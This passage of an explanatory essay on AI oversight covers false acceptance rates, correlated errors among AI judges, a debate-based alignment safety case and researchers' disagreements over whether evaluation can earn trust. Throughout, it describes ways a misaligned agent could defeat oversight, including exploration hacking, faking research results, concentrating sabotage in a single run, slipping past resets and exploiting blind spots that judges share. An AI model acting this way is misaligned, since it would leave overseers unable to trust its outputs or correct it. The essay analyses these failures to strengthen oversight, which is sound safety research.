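Training against the procedure can raise f, as it did with Wen and colleagues' evaluators. If f rises to 50 percent and nothing else changes, 500 bad actions pass along with the same 8,550 good ones, so about 5.5 percent of the passed actions are bad. An overseer who still relied on the old figure would expect only 50 bad actions to pass.

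### Which of these numbers anyone can measure

An overseer can always count how many actions pass, but can't tell from that count alone how many of them are bad. In the example, the count rises from 8,600 to 9,050 when the procedure starts missing half the bad actions, and 500 bad actions pass. The count would also be 9,050 if the procedure stayed as good as before and the system improved, proposing only 500 bad actions in 10,000. In that case, only 25 bad actions would pass.

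To tell these cases apart, the overseer needs to know f or b. She can estimate f and t from planted flaws or old decisions with known results, but the estimates apply only to actions like the ones she tested. To estimate b, she needs someone who can correctly judge a random sample of the system's proposals. People can do this for actions that just take a long time to understand. For actions that nobody can understand, they have only the failures that come to light later, which give a minimum count of the bad actions.

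Adding more AI judges doesn't solve this problem. Suppose three of them give a plan 8, 8 and 9 out of 10. The plan may deserve about 8, or it may deserve 3 and all three judges may overrate it for the same reason. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone, including how much they disagree, can't distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires comparing the scores with an outside measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two such measures that go wrong for unrelated reasons, for example an exact checker and a judge from outside the panel. With only one outside measure, its random errors look the same as an error that all the judges share.

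### A safety case built on debate

In a *safety case*, developers argue step by step from evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The sketch focuses on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

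The developers train the agent through debate to give correct answers, and they keep training it while it works. To argue that it is safe, they have to defend four claims:

| Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best play | The model avoids strategies that training would reward, or training gets stuck |
| Debaters who play this well are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases | Obfuscated arguments win, or people's answers are wrong in a consistent way |
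| The error rate stays below a limit ε during use | The agent's behaviour changes faster than retraining corrects it |
| With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome | A few well-chosen errors do enough damage |

Developers can see when the debaters stop improving, but this doesn't show that the debaters are playing well. A model might deliberately avoid some strategies so that training won't reinforce them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, a critic might never use a counterargument that would expose a whole class of hidden flaws, so training could never reward it. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting this, such as freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. But they know of no robust way to rule out exploration hacking, and they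 consider this a major gap.

The claim about correct answers needs an indirect argument, because nobody can compare the agent's answers with the truth. The version of the sketch that UK AISI posted online describes a hypothetical process that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge consider every path. This would take far too much computation to run, so the developers first prove that debate gives almost the same answers. The proof must handle obfuscated arguments and, for most protocols, requires stable answers. The protocol by Li and colleagues strengthens this step by giving a guarantee for each individual question.

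The developers then have to argue that the imaginary process is nearly always right, which depends on the human answers it uses. Random mistakes in those answers should average out over training, but consistent ones won't. In the sketch, a model imitates the human judges, so consistent errors could come from the judges' own mistakes or from the model imitating them inaccurately. Developers could test people on mathematics, where the answers are known, but people who judge mathematics well may judge research plans badly. It is also unclear how much consistent error is acceptable. The sketch's exclusion of questions that involve value judgments should reduce moral and emotional bias, but not ordinary mistakes in reasoning. UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

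*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a correct verdict does not determine what else the exchange leads the judge to believe.

Buhl and colleagues don't think their debate sketch can yet support a strong safety argument, though they hope better techniques will change this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers mostly write one to justify a system they have already built. This criticism applies to a developer who trains a model first and looks for an argument afterwards, but only partly to the debate sketch, which includes retraining during use and helped its writers decide what to research next.

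### One mistake in a million actions

Whether a small error rate is safe depends on how much harm a single error can do. At the 0.6 percent rate from the opening example, a million passed actions would include about 5,800 bad ones. If the false acceptance rate were 50 percent, about 55,000 would be bad.

If a bad action typically takes an engineer an hour to repair, repairing 5,800 of them takes about three years of one person's work. That could be acceptable in exchange for nearly a million useful actions. But if one bad action in 10,000 is a disaster, such as deleting a hospital's records and their backups, the expected number of disasters is about 0.58, and the chance of at least one is 44 percent if they occur independently. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but it supports trust only in the first.

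For an AI to have a 99 percent chance of taking a million actions without a disaster, its disaster rate must be no higher than about one in 100 million actions. Testing can hardly establish this, because researchers would need about 300 million random test cases without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the rate was that low, and the test cases would have to resemble real use.

Paul Christiano distinguishes *low-stakes* from *high-stakes* settings. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. If ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the system is next retrained, this means ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Buhl and colleagues use a result that assumes a perfect training objective. Under that assumption, the system's total damage over T decisions exceeds an aligned system's by at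 most an amount proportional to ρk√T. When T grows from 10,000 to a million, this limit grows only tenfold, so the limit on average excess damage per decision falls to a tenth. But if one decision can destroy everything, ρ is so large that the limit is useless, and nobody can retrain the system afterwards.

An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed across runs. The sketch treats each error as if a skilled schemer had chosen it, and relies on the claim that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can manage in one run. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, a run has 1,000 actions, and one action in 1,000 is bad. If the bad actions are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But the average would be the same if the agent behaved perfectly in nine runs out of ten and took ten bad actions in the tenth, which would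 let it sabotage one run in ten. So the developers need to limit the errors in each run. Resetting the data centre helps keep the agent from spreading a plan over several runs, unless it finds a way around the reset or its copies coordinate without communicating.

UK AISI doubts that the most dangerous superhuman systems will operate in low-stakes settings. It hopes that debate could filter many candidate actions before the system carries one out, so that fewer mistakes have any effect. It also finds it plausible that people make fewer errors when the consequences are severe, in which case the remaining errors would mostly be harmless. That may be true of accidents, but a system trying to cause harm would look for the high-stakes cases where people still make errors.

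### Checkers with the same blind spots

For especially important outputs, the sketch has a checker debate the finished paper several times, and people use the paper only if every debate concludes that it is true. If each debate independently missed a false paper 20 percent of the time, five debates would all miss it about 0.03 percent of the time. But if 2 percent of false papers contain a flaw that no copy of the model can find, at least 2 percent of false papers will pass, however many debates the developers run.

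The same problem arises with two different models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it *false agreement* when both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and a better model accepts 5 percent. The share that both accept is 0.5 percent if their errors are independent, and 5 percent if the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts. The share is about 2.1 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for written answers from the models they tested.

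In the opening example, the procedure passed 5 percent of bad actions, and 0.58 percent of the actions that passed were bad. Adding a checker that passes 10 percent of bad actions and all good ones would cut that share to 0.06 percent if the two made errors independently. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, the share would fall only to 0.25 percent. If the checker missed every bad action the first procedure missed, the share would stay at 0.58 percent, and any added confidence would be unwarranted.

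Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that they share many of their errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement could come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, or from mistakes in the answer key. But more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Models used as graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

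*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Model judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

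Later studies measured how much correlated errors weaken panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. By the usual formula, a panel of k judges is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the average correlation between their errors. In this study r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Some of the shared error may be reasonable disagreement, because some items were ambiguous and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

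The models on a panel can also all fail together more often than comparing them in pairs suggests. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. All three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 percent. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but no vote among the models could have solved any of them.

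Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families, using *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairs from different families had a lower correlation (0.26 versus 0.36), but their rate of false agreement was only slightly lower (8.9 versus 9.8 percent). With another type, their rate of false agreement was slightly higher. Each judge's accuracy mattered more than its family.

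They also found a way to prove, without knowing any correct answers, that models share some errors. If a model accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", it must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error. This gives a minimum for false agreement, but it misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Models that rarely contradict themselves will therefore show few shared errors on this test, even if they share many.

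Averaging many evaluators' scores can even make matters worse for an overseer who treats agreement as evidence, because when the evaluators share biases, the average becomes much more consistent but stays almost as biased. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts random error to 29 percent of one evaluator's, but reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

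A system that searches for highly rated actions will also tend to find the errors its judges share. Afrin and Shihab bound how much a panel of judges overrates the winner when the system picks the best of K candidates. If the panel's average score has a typical error of σ, the expected overrating is at most σ√(2 ln K) under their assumptions, or about 3σ for 100 candidates and 4.3σ for 10,000. This slow growth is encouraging, but the bound assumes that the panel makes large errors on few of the candidates. A system that had learned where the judges go wrong would produce such candidates more often.

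Debate has a version of this problem because the critic is often a copy of the model it criticises. The copy is well placed to expose a lie because it has the same information as the model, but it probably shares the model's honest mistakes and so is unlikely to catch them. Independent evidence, such as a test run or a measurement, can provide information that neither copy has.

### Trusting the record of the procedure

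Some researchers think that reliable evaluation is enough, so an action deserves as much trust as the track record of the procedure that passed it, even if nobody understands the action. Jan Leike gives the usual reason in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*: people can judge a possible bug that another model points out much more easily than they can find it themselves.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, defended a related view in an online discussion of the company's 2025 plan. A critic objected that amplified oversight assumes alignment in many places, such as in the idea that developers can make a debater want the truth. Shah answered that the idea is to set up a game in which honesty wins, and that the theorems assume capable players, not honest ones. He acknowledged that the theorems often show only that honesty is one winning strategy, not the only one, and that training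 may not find the strategy they describe.

The critic accepted that a human judge could want the truth but thought it wild to assume the same of an AI judge. If each generation of AI judges the next, the critic expected each to be no better aligned than the one before. Shah thought alignment could improve or worsen from one generation to the next. It could improve because a more capable model is better at finding the situations in which a model would misbehave, and developers can then train its successor on them.

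Google DeepMind's approach supplements evaluation with monitoring and access controls in case the model turns out to be misaligned. Shah almost never calls the document describing this approach a plan, partly because people in AI safety now expect a plan to estimate how likely it is to fail. The document therefore gives no figure for how much trust a passed evaluation deserves.

People who trust the record should accept error rates as evidence, especially those measured on models trained to fool the judge. A rise in false acceptances after that training would count against their view. The commenter who debated verification with John Wentworth in 2022 said a real software vulnerability would also be counterevidence if people found it hard to confirm even after someone pointed it out.

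### Wanting to know why the action works

A more demanding position is that high-stakes actions also require understanding, because a record covers only the conditions in which people collected it. Suppose an AI system speeds up an online shop by storing each price for an hour before looking it up again. The change passes every test. Two years later, the shop starts holding ten-minute sales and charges thousands of customers the wrong amount. A reviewer who had only seen the change pass would have had no particular reason to think of this problem, but one who understood that the change relied on prices changing slowly could have warned the people planning the sales.

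Evaluating the change again before the first sale would also have worked, if somebody had noticed that conditions had changed in a way that mattered. When the stakes are low, people can wait for the first complaints and then fix the problem, but when the stakes are high, they need to predict where an action will stop working. The debate sketch has the same difficulty, because without the option of retraining after mistakes, its developers would need some other reason to expect the agent to stay honest in unfamiliar situations. Buhl and colleagues hope that studying the model's internal workings could help, although this would help people understand the system and not each action.

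Requiring understanding has drawbacks. People would have to give up good actions that nobody can explain, such as medical treatments whose mechanism is unknown, and they often think they understand something when they don't. A certified proof deserves trust even if nobody understands it, since a theorem can't stop being true when conditions change. Requiring understanding therefore makes the most sense for actions that are hard to reverse and whose success depends on conditions that may change.

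An experiment could test how much understanding adds. One group of reviewers would study an action until they could explain it, and another would evaluate it only with AI help. Researchers would then describe new conditions and ask both groups whether the action would still work. If the group with AI help predicted failures as well as the other group, the argument that reviewers need understanding to judge new situations would be much weaker. If it did much worse, a good record in familiar conditions would be a poor reason to approve an irreversible action.

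### Doubting that outputs can earn trust

Shah's critic held that no evaluation of outputs can support trust in a sufficiently capable system. The critic saw amplified oversight as ordinary training on human feedback with extra steps that make it harder to tell whether it works. Users can still trick models trained this way into breaking their rules, and the critic expected the method to work less well as systems became smarter and acted more independently. Shah thinks training on human feedback currently works, which the critic called the crux of their disagreement.

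They also disagreed about evidence. The critic could not think of a study of current systems that would show that debate will still work for much more capable ones, even if current systems turned out to find refuting a lie easier than telling one. Shah replied that people can object to any alignment method by saying that it might fail and that a capable system would then get past every other defence. He wanted a more detailed argument for why a particular defence would fail.

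In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says he thinks his disagreement with Christiano comes mostly from whether checking solutions is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate work in a deep and general sense. Wentworth doubts that it is, citing ordinary household goods as evidence. Buyers can easily see whether a chair holds them up, but may not notice that its shape is slowly hurting their back. Likewise, people can delegate the parts of AI safety that are easy to check, but these may not include everything they need.

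He also said in 2022 that he wasn't reassured by the fact that nobody had produced a vulnerability that people couldn't confirm. People would usually fail to notice such vulnerabilities if they existed, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that there are none. As indirect evidence for his concern, he noted that juries often reach wrong verdicts even though lawyers on each side point out the flaws in the other's case. Another reader answered that a jury may get the facts wrong without misjudging the arguments it heard, for example because the lawyers argued badly.

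The critic's position is hard to refute, but it gives developers no way to tell a better oversight method from a worse one. Experiments on current systems can at least do that, and they have already exposed methods that fail. Wentworth's version is easier to test. Researchers could have the strongest available model hide vulnerabilities in software, then show each one to reviewers with AI help and count how often they can confirm it. If reviewers often failed, that would seriously weaken Leike's argument, which depends on people recognising a flaw once they see it. If they nearly always succeeded, Wentworth would have less reason to worry about flaws that somebody points out, but he could still worry about flaws that no critic finds, or that a critic finds and doesn't report.
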